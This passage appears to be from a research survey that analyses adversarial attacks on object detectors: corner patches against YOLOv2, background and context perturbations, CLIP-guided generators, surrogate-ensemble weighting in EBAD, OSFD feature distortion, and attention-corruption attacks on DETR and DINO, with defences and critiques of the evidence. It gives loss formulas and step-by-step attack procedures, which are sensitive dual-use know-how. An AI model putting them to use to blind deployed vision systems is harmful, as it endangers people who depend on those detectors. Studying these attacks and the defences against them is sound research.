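To hide the trains in a photograph, the attack starts from a black patch and finds the grid cells where YOLOv2 should detect a train. It then adjusts the patch, z, to raise the sum of the classification losses for "train" in those cells. The loss excludes objectness scores. The attack stops when YOLOv2 no longer detects a train, or after 250 steps.

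Saha and colleagues left out photographs in which the patch would overlap an object of the attacked class. They also ignored false detections at the patch, which would have lowered the score without affecting the real objects. The table shows mAP on VOC 2007 with different patches in the corner.

| Patch | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| White | 76.3 |
| Random noise | 76.2 |
| Out-of-context image content | 75.9 |
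| Adversarial, computed for each image | 55.4 |

Covering the corner with the first three patches did no harm, so the adversarial pattern must have caused the drop. Saha and colleagues also trained one patch per class on half of the photographs and tested the patches on the other half, where they lowered mAP from 76.9 to 56.2.

Saha and colleagues also confirmed how the patch reaches the objects by shrinking the filters in YOLOv2's later layers to one cell, which greatly reduces the receptive fields. This version scored 59.6 both with and without the reusable patches. Among the attacks in this section, this is the best evidence that pixels outside an object can decide whether a detector finds it, because both versions had the same number of changed pixels and differed only in the detector's access to distant pixels.

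This result is weaker evidence that the detector relies on the meaning of the scene. The out-of-context patch also changed what the corner showed, yet mAP barely moved. The adversarial patch may send a strong disruptive signal through the receptive field without suggesting a different scene. Its pixel values have no tight limit, so large changes can make up for the weak influence of distant pixels. If a pixel in the corner has a tenth of the effect of a pixel on the object, changing it by 100 does roughly as much as changing the other by 10. The result therefore does not show that a faint perturbation in the corner would work.

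The effect also varied widely between classes. The reusable patches cut AP from 79.3 to 29.7 for aeroplanes and from 87.6 to 42.1 for trains, but only from 77.4 to 77.1 for dining tables. The tables may have remained easy to detect because the chairs and people usually found around them stay visible when the patch is in the corner. From a simple account of context, one might expect those surroundings to make tables more vulnerable than aeroplanes or trains.

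Saha and colleagues call this a blindness attack, but AP for trains falls whether YOLOv2 misses a train or labels it a bus. They tested relabelling separately on photographs that did not contain the target class. They scored it by changing every true label to the target label, so mAP started at zero and would rise if the attack succeeded. It reached 18.6 after up to 2,000 steps per image. A patch can therefore give some objects a chosen wrong label from a distance, without changing the objects' own pixels.

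All of these tests used gradients from the YOLOv2 model under attack, so they don't show that the attacks transfer. Other detectors may also be less vulnerable. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack, and say that the smaller receptive fields of Faster R-CNN's features help it resist local perturbations.

### Training a detector to use less context

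To defend against the patch, Saha and colleagues trained YOLOv2 to depend less on what lies outside each object's box. Their method, Grad-Defense, measures how strongly each cell of an intermediate feature map affects a detection. If y is the confidence of the detection and A is the feature map, with channels k, the influence of cell (i, j) is

$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|, \qquad \hat\beta_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}$$

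The second formula turns each influence into a share of the total. Training then adds the loss

$$L = -\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

where B is the detected box. If the influences add up to 20 and the cells inside the box account for 15, the loss is −0.75. It reaches its minimum of −1 when all the influence comes from inside.

The next table compares this defence with others against the reusable patches. Saha and colleagues computed new patches for each defended model.

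| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP without attack | mAP under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial training, 30-step attacks | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20.0 |
| Penalty on gradients at the pixels | 65.8 | 49.0 | 16.8 |
| Training with out-of-context objects | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| One-cell filters in later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |

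Grad-Defense removed almost half the damage and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.8 points. The two versions that resisted the patch better lowered it by 11 and 17 points. These losses don't measure the value of context alone, because smaller filters also reduce the network's capacity and make large objects harder to detect, and pasting objects into the training photographs hides parts of other objects.

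Grad-Defense reduces YOLOv2's accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the detector can do without some of its sensitivity to distant pixels. The detector may still need context, because the defence limits influence at only one layer, where the cells inside a box already contain information from pixels outside it. This is probably also why the patch still does some damage.

Defences that look for the patch itself did poorly against an attacker who knew about them. Blurring the image raised mAP under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but patches trained with the blur in place lowered it to 53.3. A separate network recognised 98% of the attacked images. When the attacker also tried to fool this network, the network's accuracy fell to 6%, and YOLOv2's mAP was still only 57.7.

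### Disturbing the whole background

A patch in one corner leaves most of the surroundings intact, whereas the contextual adversarial perturbation (CAP), proposed by Zhang, Zhou and Li in 2020, makes objects vanish by damaging the features around a detector's region proposals. Winter and colleagues credit CAP with high transferability, but they list only Faster R-CNN as a detector it was tested on. Any transfer was therefore probably between versions of Faster R-CNN, which is easier than transfer to an unrelated detector.

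CAP can change the entire image, including the objects, so a fall in mAP cannot by itself show that damage to the context was responsible. Its measure of perturbation size also makes comparison difficult. Winter and colleagues list the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the mean squared change over all pixels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

If every pixel value changes by 10, the mean squared error (MSE) is 100 and the PSNR is about 28 decibels. Changing 1% of the values by 100 gives the same PSNR, but only the first image would meet a perturbation budget of 10 per pixel value. Isolating the effect of context would require running CAP with and without the part of its loss that targets the surroundings, under the same limit on pixel changes.

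Background attacks leave the object alone. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) builds its perturbation from two masks:

$$P^c = T \odot M_{fg} + P \odot M_{bg}$$

Here T is the original object, P is the current perturbation, and M_fg selects the object and M_bg its surroundings. After each update, the attack restores the object and keeps only the changes around it. The design is based partly on the observation that larger perturbations and ones closer to the object work better. Convolutional receptive fields would produce both effects even if the detector had learned nothing about typical scenes. Area is also a serious confound, because an object 50 pixels square at the centre of a region 200 pixels square has 15 times as many pixels around it as inside it.

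Lian, Mei and colleagues (2027), in *Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack*, aim to create background perturbations that work on many objects and detectors. They optimise the background step by step, like training a neural network, and prove that the procedure converges under mild conditions. To improve transfer, they use a new ensemble strategy to combine perturbations and add a smoothness constraint so that the parts join seamlessly.

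The usual smoothness penalty is total variation, which Nguyen and colleagues describe. Each pixel contributes the square root of the sum of its squared differences from one horizontal and one vertical neighbour, so differences of 3 and 4 contribute 5. Lian and colleagues use a modified constraint. Such penalties favour gradual changes over isolated noisy pixels, and the smoother perturbation may also transfer better because it survives resizing.

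Lian and colleagues conclude from their digital and physical tests that background variations matter far more to machine vision than researchers had recognised. The success of an optimised background is not enough to establish this, because such a background, like the corner patch, may exploit the network's sensitivity to unusual pixels without changing the kind of scene the detector recognises. The experiments with natural background changes are better evidence about ordinary context, although these changes mostly caused detectors to miss objects rather than give them a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

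A fair test would give the attacker the same number of pixels and the same perturbation budget inside and outside the object, and then vary the distance. In the closest existing test, Yin and colleagues confined ADC's perturbation to the victim object's box. The attack then fooled the detector less often, but it also had fewer pixels to change.

### Making the surroundings resemble the target's

Background attacks mostly aim to hide objects. *Targeted Context Attack for Object Detection* instead aims to make the detector assign a chosen wrong label. Winter and colleagues argue that attacks which only raise the target label's score do badly when that label has little to do with the scene. They therefore add a network that classifies contextual information, and they change both the victim object's classification and its context. Their goal is to bring the original context closer to the target's.

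A simple objective of this kind would be

$$L = -\log p_t(\text{victim}) - \lambda\log h_t(\text{surroundings})$$

where p_t is the surrogate detector's probability for the target label, h_t is the context network's probability that the surroundings suit that label, and λ sets the weight of the context term. This formula illustrates the idea and is not necessarily the loss in the paper. To make a car on a road look like a boat, the first term would change the evidence from the car and the second would make the road look more like water to the context network.

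Unlike the helper-object attack by Cai and colleagues, this approach does not require the detector to relabel other objects, so it could also exploit the background. But the context network is itself a neural network, so an adversarial perturbation can fool it. If the perturbation makes only that network treat the road as water, the black-box detector will still use the road as evidence for a car. Both the change in context and the change in the victim object therefore have to transfer.

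The attack used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, and its other test detectors were five of the six that Cai and colleagues attacked. Winter and colleagues list no public code for it and did not run it, so their benchmark does not compare it with CAA or EBAD. Setting λ to zero and leaving everything else unchanged would test the effect of context directly. Both versions could alter the whole image within the same budget, so any difference in success would come from the context term. A second control, such as a context network trained with shuffled labels, would still be useful, because an extra loss can make a perturbation less specific to the surrogate for reasons unrelated to context.

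### Learning a perturbation generator with CLIP

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image, or one patch for a class. A generative attack trains a network, called a generator, to produce a perturbation for any image in a single pass. Most such attacks learned from ImageNet photographs, which usually show one main object. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) trained a generator on VOC and COCO photographs. Its surrogates were multi-label classifiers, which list the classes in an image but give no boxes.

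GAMA gets information about scenes from CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP converts both images and text into vectors, called embeddings, and places matching images and captions close together. Training the generator involves these steps:

1. Before training, the attacker writes short descriptions of pairs of classes, such as "a photo depicts car and bicycle", and computes their CLIP embeddings.
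2. For each training photograph, the attacker samples some of these descriptions and picks the one whose embedding is least similar to the photograph's. For a sofa and a bottle, it might be the car and bicycle.
3. The generator perturbs the photograph, and the surrogate computes features for the clean and perturbed versions.
4. The generator's weights change so that the perturbed features move away from the clean ones and towards the unsuitable description.

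GAMA uses a co-occurrence matrix only to discard descriptions of classes that never appear together in the training data, not to assign labels to objects.

Let z be the clean features, ẑ the perturbed features, ρ_txt the embedding of the chosen description and ρ_img CLIP's embedding of the clean photograph. All four are vectors of length K. The two losses that use CLIP are

$$L_{txt} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\lVert \hat z-\rho_{txt}\rVert^2 + \max(0,\ \alpha-\lVert \hat z-z\rVert)\right)$$

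$$L_{img} = -\frac{1}{K}\lVert \rho_{img}-\hat z\rVert^2$$

Aich and colleagues set α to 1, so if the clean and perturbed features are 0.4 apart, the second term in the first loss is 0.6. That term becomes zero once the distance reaches 1. A third loss lowers the cosine similarity between z and ẑ. Training minimises the sum of the three losses.

The surrogate's features and CLIP's embeddings have the same length, but nothing in the method aligns the two spaces. For example, the 17th entry might respond to wheels in one space but not in the other. Moving ẑ towards the embedding for "car and bicycle" therefore need not make the surrogate's features more like those of a car and a bicycle. The description could just give the attack another direction in which to push them.

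### GAMA against object detectors

Aich and colleagues tested the generators on Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, DETR and Deformable DETR, with a perturbation budget of 10. The next table gives the average mAP over these four detectors, which was 59.4 without an attack. GAP, CDA, TAP and BIA are earlier generative attacks that do not use CLIP. GAP and CDA target the surrogate's final output, while TAP and BIA target features in a middle layer.

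| Training photographs | Surrogate classifier | GAP | CDA | TAP | BIA | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | VGG-19 | 39.9 | 24.4 | 32.9 | 29.9 | 17.0 |
| VOC | ResNet-152 | 38.0 | 27.9 | 34.6 | 26.4 | 12.1 |
| COCO | VGG-19 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 11.3 | 22.3 | 18.7 |
| COCO | ResNet-152 | 13.4 | 28.3 | 13.2 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| COCO | DenseNet-169 | 24.5 | 27.7 | 15.2 | 22.5 | 5.6 |

Perturbations learned entirely from classifiers can evidently severely degrade detectors. With ResNet-152 and VOC, GAMA reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 58.2 to 17.2 and DETR's from 60.7 to 8.0. As with dispersion reduction, any error counts as success. GAMA has no target label for a particular object, so these results are not direct evidence about wrong-label attacks.

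They also show that CLIP is not necessary. With VGG-19 and COCO, TAP did more damage than GAMA, although it only pushes apart the clean and perturbed features of one layer. GAMA's advantage was largest when the generator was trained on VOC and the detectors on COCO. With ResNet-152, GAMA beat the best earlier attack by 14.3 points after training on VOC but by only 1.2 after training on COCO. CLIP's features may therefore help mainly by making the generator less dependent on one dataset, which is close to the reason Aich and colleagues give for using its image encoder.

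All five attacks could change the whole image within the same budget, so GAMA's better results did not come from changing a larger area. In its ablation, each CLIP loss strengthened the attack, but the test covered only two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and its baseline had no CLIP loss. The ablation did not replace the two-object descriptions with one-object descriptions or random vectors, so it cannot show that information about which objects appear together was useful.

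Results with different CLIP models give some reason to doubt that CLIP's information about scene context explains GAMA's results. After training on VOC, GAMA reduced an ImageNet ResNet-50 to 22.3% accuracy with the CLIP model ViT-B/16, but only to 49.6% with the closely related ViT-B/32. BIA, which does not use CLIP, reduced it to 48.6% with VGG-19 as the surrogate. Matching figures suggest that the CLIP comparison used the same surrogate. Both CLIP models should encode that sofas and bicycles belong in different scenes, so this information alone cannot explain the difference between them.

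### Differences between parts of an image

The same group also tried to learn from multi-object photographs without text. In *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, Aich, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to make the features at each place in a photograph resemble features from elsewhere in it. In a picture of a cyclist, for example, it might make the features at the person's head more like those at the bicycle's tyre.

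For one layer, let q be the perturbed feature vector at some location, n the clean vector at the same location, and p_1 to p_R clean vectors from other locations. The local loss is

$$L_{local} = -\log\frac{e^{q\cdot n/\tau}}{e^{q\cdot n/\tau}+\sum_{r=1}^{R}e^{q\cdot p_r/\tau}}$$

with τ set to 0.07. The attack maximises this loss, averaged over several layers, together with a global loss that measures the overall difference between clean and perturbed features.

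Suppose there are two other locations. Before the attack, q has a similarity of 0.9 to its own clean vector and 0.2 to each of the others, so the fraction is almost 1 and the loss is almost 0. If the perturbation changes these similarities to 0.3 and 0.5, the fraction falls to 0.03 and the loss rises to 3.6.

Aich and colleagues note that several patches may cover one object and that one patch may cover parts of several objects. The loss only requires the features at different locations to differ, so it would also work on a photograph of a single motorbike by making the features at the tyre more like those at the engine.

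The test results fit this broader reading. The table shows accuracy after attacks trained on VOC. The paper calls TAP "TDA".

| Classifiers under attack | TDA | Local patch differences |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, multi-label, different from the surrogate | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| COCO, multi-label | 39.8% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet, single-label | 69.9% | 45.1% |

If the attack worked by exploiting relations between objects, its advantage should have been clearest on VOC and COCO. It gained only about one point there, but almost 25 on ImageNet, where most photographs have one main object. The ImageNet gain also depends on how well the rival attack performed. In the GAMA paper, TAP used the same surrogate, training dataset and budget, and left the same six types of ImageNet classifier with an average accuracy of 43.6%. Local patch differences left them with 45.1%, which makes it the slightly weaker attack,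 so differences in training may account for much of the apparent gain.

In the paper's ablation, the local and global losses worked best together, again with the attack allowed to change the whole image. This supports comparing features locally, but it does not isolate the effect of context. To isolate it, researchers could train one generator with patches from other objects in the photograph and another with an equal number of patches from the same object.

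Aich and colleagues tested local patch differences only on classifiers, so their effect on detectors is unknown. They also ran one targeted test, in which the attack tried to make the classifier label every image "person". With full access to the classifier and a budget of 16, their attack scored 35.0%, against 34.6% for GAP and 34.9% for CDA. The large gain on ImageNet when any wrong label counted did not appear in this targeted test.

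## Surrogate ensembles, backbone features and tests on newer detectors

If the context explanation is right, changing the scene around the victim object should help an attacker a lot. Two later attacks improve transfer by other means. EBAD combines its surrogate detectors more carefully, and OSFD uses no labels and distorts the features from a surrogate's backbone. Winter and colleagues have since run both on the same photographs as the 2022 helper-object attack, which they call CAA (context-aware attack), and tested the resulting images on newer detectors.

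### Balancing the surrogates in EBAD

*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) points out that when an attacker adds up the losses of several surrogate detectors, one detector can dominate the sum. This rarely happens with classifiers, because most of them train with the same loss, but detectors have different losses. For wrong-label attacks on VOC photographs, YOLOv3's loss is almost 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so the sum mostly follows YOLOv3.

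EBAD gives each of its N surrogates the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N L_i}$$

where L_i is the loss of surrogate i on the image under attack. If the losses are 60 and 1, the weights are 61/120 = 0.51 and 61/2 = 30.5, and both weighted losses come to 30.5. CAA also weights its surrogates, but it fixes the ratio at 4 to 1 in favour of Faster R-CNN. In this example, that would leave YOLOv3's weighted loss 15 times as large as the other.

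Balancing needs only the surrogates. EBAD then adapts the weights to one black-box detector:

1. The attacker computes a perturbation with the balanced weights and submits the image.
2. If the attack fails, the attacker raises and lowers the weight of one surrogate by a fixed step and computes a new perturbation for each setting.
3. The attacker keeps the setting that gives the lowest loss on the black-box detector, then moves on to the next surrogate's weight.

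The third step requires a loss value from the black-box detector, whereas CAA uses only labels and boxes. Winter and colleagues therefore call this a grey-box setting.

### Balanced weights compared with helper objects

The ablation follows the setup of the 2022 experiments, including the surrogates (Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3) and the success criterion. The table shows fooling rates averaged over RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR. Versions with feedback could make up to five queries.

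| Attack | VOC, budget 10 | VOC, budget 30 | COCO, budget 10 | COCO, budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9.8% | 19.1% | 4.6% | 10.5% |
| Equal weights, then feedback | 24.2% | 48.0% | 15.0% | 31.0% |
| Balanced weights | 27.9% | 48.0% | 16.0% | 31.4% |
| Balanced weights, then feedback | 48.7% | 76.1% | 30.6% | 57.6% |
| CAA (helper objects) | 27.2% | 49.4% | 15.5% | 32.2% |

Balanced weights without feedback do about as well as CAA on average, even though the balanced attack relabels one object in a single attempt, while CAA adds helper objects and gets several attempts. Weighting the surrogates properly can therefore help an attacker about as much as adding helper objects. Using both might help more, but Cai and colleagues do not report testing helper objects with balanced weights.

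Detectors differ consistently in ways the averages don't show. CAA does better than balanced weights on DETR at every budget and on both datasets, for example by 20.2% to 12.2% on VOC at a budget of 10. Since DETR's object queries attend to one another, this could be a real effect of context. But attention between objects does not explain the pattern across detectors, because CAA is also ahead in every test on FoveaBox, which has no such attention, and behind in every test on RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN.

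The surrogate results explain why balancing helps. With equal weights and a budget of 10 on VOC, the attack fooled YOLOv3 on 91.5% of images but Faster R-CNN on only 27.9%. Balancing changed these rates to 85.7% and 71.1%.

Balancing seems mostly to undo the harm of adding YOLOv3. With Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate, the average fooling rate on the same five black-box detectors was 28.7%, about the same as for the balanced pair. Adding a second surrogate raised the average only when the attack used feedback. With feedback, the average rose to 48.7% for two surrogates, 57.4% for three and 67.7% for five.

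As with CAA, part of the gain from feedback may come from having several attempts. A control with the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much the black-box detector's loss contributes. Either way, the gain of about 21 points on VOC at a budget of 10 came without helper objects.

### How OSFD distorts backbone features

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (AAAI 2024), Ding, Chen and colleagues begin by arguing that detectors rely more on local regions of an image than classifiers do, because a detector has to place its boxes precisely, while a classifier can use the whole image to choose a category. This seems to contradict the context explanation. They use this claim to justify concentrating the attack on objects and their immediate surroundings, but do not test it separately.

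The two views contradict each other less than they seem to, because a detector could place a box from local evidence and still choose its label partly from the scene. Both views also fit Kayhan and van Gemert's finding that the most useful context lies close to the object.

Ding and colleagues chose the backbone because detectors differ most in their necks and heads, while many use the same or similar backbones. OSFD searches for a perturbed image x̃ that makes the following loss as large as possible:

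$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\big(F_{ij}(T(\tilde x)) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\big)^2$$

F_ij(x) is the j-th feature value at stage i of the surrogate's backbone for the original image x, and N_i is the number of values at that stage. T is a random transformation of the perturbed image, and k is 3.

The factor k determines whether the attack raises or lowers a feature. Suppose k is 3 and a feature on a dog has the value 4 in the original image, so the loss compares the perturbed feature with 3 × 4 = 12. The perturbed feature starts at about 4, which gives a squared difference of about 64. Lowering the feature to 1 increases the squared difference to 121, while raising it to 7 reduces it to 25. Because the attack maximizes the loss, it weakens strong features, which mostly lie on objects. If k were 1, raising or lowering the feature by the same amount would increase the loss equally.

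The transformation has the opposite effect near the edge of an object. If T rotates the image slightly, part of the dog's edge lands on a cell that held only background in the original. The reference value there is close to 0, so a perturbed feature of 2 contributes 4 to the loss and a feature of 5 contributes 25, which leads the attack to strengthen the feature. The surrogate then loses the original box and outputs many false boxes around the object. Other detectors produce the false boxes less reliably but usually still miss the original object.

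OSFD rotates the image by up to 7 degrees around its centre or the centre of an object. It also enlarges and pads the image by an amount that depends on the size of an object, and blurs the result. These transformations make the attack transfer much better. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, the average mAP of seven black-box detectors was 0.039 under the full attack and 0.195 when the attack used no transformations. Leaving out only rotation gave 0.062, and leaving out only resizing or only blurring gave less than 0.05.

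### Feature attacks borrowed from classifiers

Ding and colleagues compared OSFD with four existing attacks developed on classifier features. NRDM pushes perturbed features away from the original ones. FDA weakens features above the average across channels and strengthens those below it. NAA and RPA use gradients to estimate which features matter most. In this comparison, all four worked on the features of a surrogate detector and used momentum and random resizing, which are standard methods for improving transfer.

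The tests used 2,000 VOC photographs, 200 steps and a perturbation budget of 5. The table shows mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, averaged across the seven detectors other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Backbone | No attack | Four classifier feature attacks | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 0.636 | 0.272 to 0.329 | 0.118 |
| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 0.616 | 0.079 to 0.138 | 0.042 |
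| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 0.622 | 0.083 to 0.147 | 0.039 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 0.617 | 0.109 to 0.437 | 0.054 |

With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, the classifier attacks leave the other detectors with mAPs of roughly 0.27 to 0.33, while OSFD leaves 0.12. The gap is far smaller with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, partly because the best classifier attack, FDA, already removes 87% of the average mAP. In both cases, OSFD leaves less than half the mAP that its best rival does. So whether classifier attacks do poorly on detectors, as Ding and colleagues state, depends heavily on the surrogate. FDA is the best of the four attacks with VFNet but almost useless with Mask R-CNN's Swin backbone, where it leaves an average mAP of 0.437.

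NRDM allows a more controlled comparison because it is identical to OSFD when k is 1 and both use the same resizing method. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, raising k from 1 to 3 lowers the average mAP from 0.272 to 0.150. Replacing the resizing method with OSFD's own transformations lowers it further, to 0.118. Most of OSFD's advantage over NRDM therefore comes from weakening strong features. OSFD does not use information about which objects belong together.

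OSFD has no target label, however. Its success says little about whether a detector would give a particular boat the label "car".

### The three attacks on newer detectors

For their main comparison, Winter and colleagues tested COCO-trained detectors on VOC 2007 photographs. CAA and EBAD used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates. EBAD could query only these two, so it could not adapt its weights to the black-box detectors. The table shows the percentage of each detector's original mAP that the attack removed, with CAA and EBAD both at a nominal ε of 30. The EBAD results use feedback from YOLOv3, which transferred slightly better than feedback from Faster R-CNN.

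| Black-box detector | Backbone | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 77.6% | (surrogate) |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

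Winter and colleagues write that OSFD cuts DINO's mAP by at most 27.3%, but their results include a 40.2% drop with Mask R-CNN as the surrogate.

CAA and EBAD are within about two mAP points of each other on all five detectors. CAA relabels helper objects as well as the victim object, and every changed label lowers mAP, so this measure should favour CAA. Relabelling helper objects therefore shows no clear advantage on DETR or the newer models. The benchmark did not count how often the target label appeared, so CAA could still have an advantage on that measure.

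OSFD did far more damage, but it accepts any error, while the other two try to change labels. The other two also had the advantage of larger perturbations. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 56 for CAA, whose ε limits only each step, compared with 30 for EBAD and 7 for OSFD. Winter and colleagues also measured visibility with LPIPS, a distance between images that is computed by a neural network and follows human judgement fairly well. By this measure, OSFD's perturbations from YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN were the hardest to see, averaging at most 0.20, compared with 0.31 for CAA and 0.40 for EBAD. With ε set to 10, CAA's effect fell to 23.9% on DETR, 3.8% on YOLOX and 0.7% on DINO.

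Two further scores help separate wrong labels from other errors. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so false boxes and missed objects lower it but wrong labels do not. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of true objects that the detector finds and labels correctly.

| Detector and attack | Drop in AP_loc | Drop in CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate), CAA | 59.7% | 80.7% |
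| DETR, CAA | 35.2% | 28.7% |
| DETR, EBAD | 20.1% | 34.3% |
| DETR, OSFD from YOLOv3 | 93.9% | 66.7% |

On its surrogate, CAA harms labelling more than localisation, as a wrong-label attack should. On DETR it harms localisation more, which suggests that much of the transferred damage is not a change of label. Some of it may come from the helper objects that CAA adds, since Winter and colleagues note that the attack can produce spurious detections. EBAD still harms labelling more than localisation on DETR. The published AP_loc and CSR results for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical in every column, though the detectors' mAPs differ. This is presumably a copying error, and neither set is usable.

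### The same detector after more training

In another experiment, Winter and colleagues kept the architecture fixed. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on unattacked VOC photographs, which left its clean mAP at 75.8, and then repeated the attacks from the main benchmark, apparently reusing the perturbations computed on the original detector. mAP under attack rose from 12.3 to 28.0 with CAA at an ε of 10, from 22.0 to 48.7 with EBAD at an ε of 10, and only from 6.6 to 8.3 with OSFD.

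Winter and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better match between the training and test photographs, but the same change hardly helped against OSFD. The wrong-label perturbations seem to depend on details of the original weights that a little training can change, even when the scene, backbone design and detection head stay the same. Fine-tuning could also have changed how YOLOv3 uses context, though a scene that contradicts the target label also contradicted it before the fine-tuning.

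Results from fine-tuning on attacked images suggest that CAA and OSFD use overlapping features. YOLOv3 had an mAP of 6.0 under CAA at 30. Fine-tuning on OSFD images, which contain no planned labels, raised this to 65.1, almost as high as fine-tuning on CAA images did (66.3). The reverse worked less well, as fine-tuning on CAA images gave an mAP of 53.0 under OSFD, compared with 69.1 for fine-tuning on OSFD images. If CAA worked mainly through its planned labels, whether plausible or implausible together, training on label-free distortions should have helped much less against it.

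### Shared backbones

The ranking of the detectors in the main benchmark matches their backbones better than their heads. DETR and FCOS have little in common except a ResNet-50 backbone, which they share with the Faster R-CNN surrogate, and CAA removes 41% to 55% of their mAP. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN and has a very similar head, but here it uses a Swin-T backbone, and CAA removes only 16% of its mAP.

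Whether a detector uses attention between objects predicts the results poorly. DETR uses it and is the most vulnerable of the five to CAA, while YOLOX, a convolutional detector without it, loses only 11%. This also counts against a simple form of the context explanation, in which detectors that can combine information from the whole scene should resist wrong labels best.

Ding and colleagues also conclude that similar backbones share vulnerabilities even when necks and heads differ. When TOG used VFNet, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, as its surrogate, it left DETR with an mAP of 0.046 and YOLOX with 0.405. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion on driving scenes, where an attack on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 left RetinaNet with the same backbone at 2.2 mAP but Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T at 17.0.

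The EBAD paper has an even cleaner test, though on segmentation networks. Without an attack, their mean IoU on street scenes was about 78. A PGD attack computed on PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced DeepLabV3 with the same backbone to 5.1, but reduced PSPNet with the deeper ResNet-101 only to 24.2. The attack therefore transferred much better to a different network with the same backbone than to the same network with a deeper one. On VOC, switching six surrogates from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 backbones lowered the score of an attacked PSPNet with ResNet-101 from 24.3 to 12.5, without any queries to it.

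All of those segmentation tests were untargeted. A shared backbone is not enough for targeted attacks, which try to produce a chosen label. Cai and colleagues tried to change the label of a region for both a detector, RetinaNet, and a segmentation network, PSPNet. Perturbations from surrogate detectors had little effect on PSPNet, and those from segmentation surrogates almost never changed RetinaNet's label, although the segmentation surrogates and PSPNet all used ResNet-50, which is also a common backbone in detectors. Differences in training data may have contributed to this poor transfer, since the detectors were trained on COCO and the segmentation networks on street scenes. Using both kinds of surrogate together raised success to 60% to 70% on each network at a perturbation budget of 10.

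Cai and colleagues also tested EBAD with Deformable DETR instead of YOLOv3 as the second surrogate, alongside Faster R-CNN. On VOC at a budget of 20, with balancing and feedback, this raised the fooling rate by 8 points on both DETR (from 48.0% to 56.0%) and RetinaNet (from 66.9% to 74.9%). The surrogate with attention therefore worked better than YOLOv3, but the improvement was no larger on DETR, which also uses attention, than on RetinaNet, which does not.

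### Attacking the encoder's attention

CAA and EBAD barely affect DINO with a Swin-L backbone, which could mean that the detector is robust or that the surrogates were a poor match. White-box attacks can help distinguish these possibilities. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed et al., August 2026) introduces a white-box attack that directly targets the attention weights in the encoders of DETR and DINO.

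The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and finds the encoder cells that lie inside detected boxes. For each of these cells, it takes the scores that determine how strongly the cell attends to every other cell, and replaces them with a corrupted set. It then uses PGD to adjust the pixels until the real scores come close to the corrupted ones. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets and contains no labels or boxes.

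Suppose a cell on a dog has scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0 for four cells. After the softmax, it gives 92% of its attention to the first cell, about 5% to the second and under 2% to each of the others. Jayasundara and colleagues tested four ways of corrupting such scores:

- Dispersion sets all the scores to 0, so each cell gets 25%.
- Re-ranking subtracts each score from the highest one, which gives 0, 3, 4 and 4. The first cell now gets about 1% and the last two 42% each.
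- Permutation shuffles the scores among the cells.
- Peak suppression gives the highest score to the cell that had the lowest, and the lowest score to all the others.

With a budget of 8 and ten steps, dispersion cut the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 from 42.1 to 0.97 on COCO. The other three versions left it below 3, while random noise of the same size left it at 39.9. DINO uses deformable attention, in which each cell reads from only a few learned positions, and the attack changes the weights of those positions instead. Re-ranking cut the mAP of DINO with a Swin-L from 56.8 to 1.44. AFOG, which raises the detection loss, left DETR at 4.1 and DINO at 7.3.

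The detector that seemed almost immune to CAA therefore collapses when an attacker has its gradients. It resisted the attacks in the transfer benchmark mostly because the perturbations transferred poorly, rather than because it is robust.

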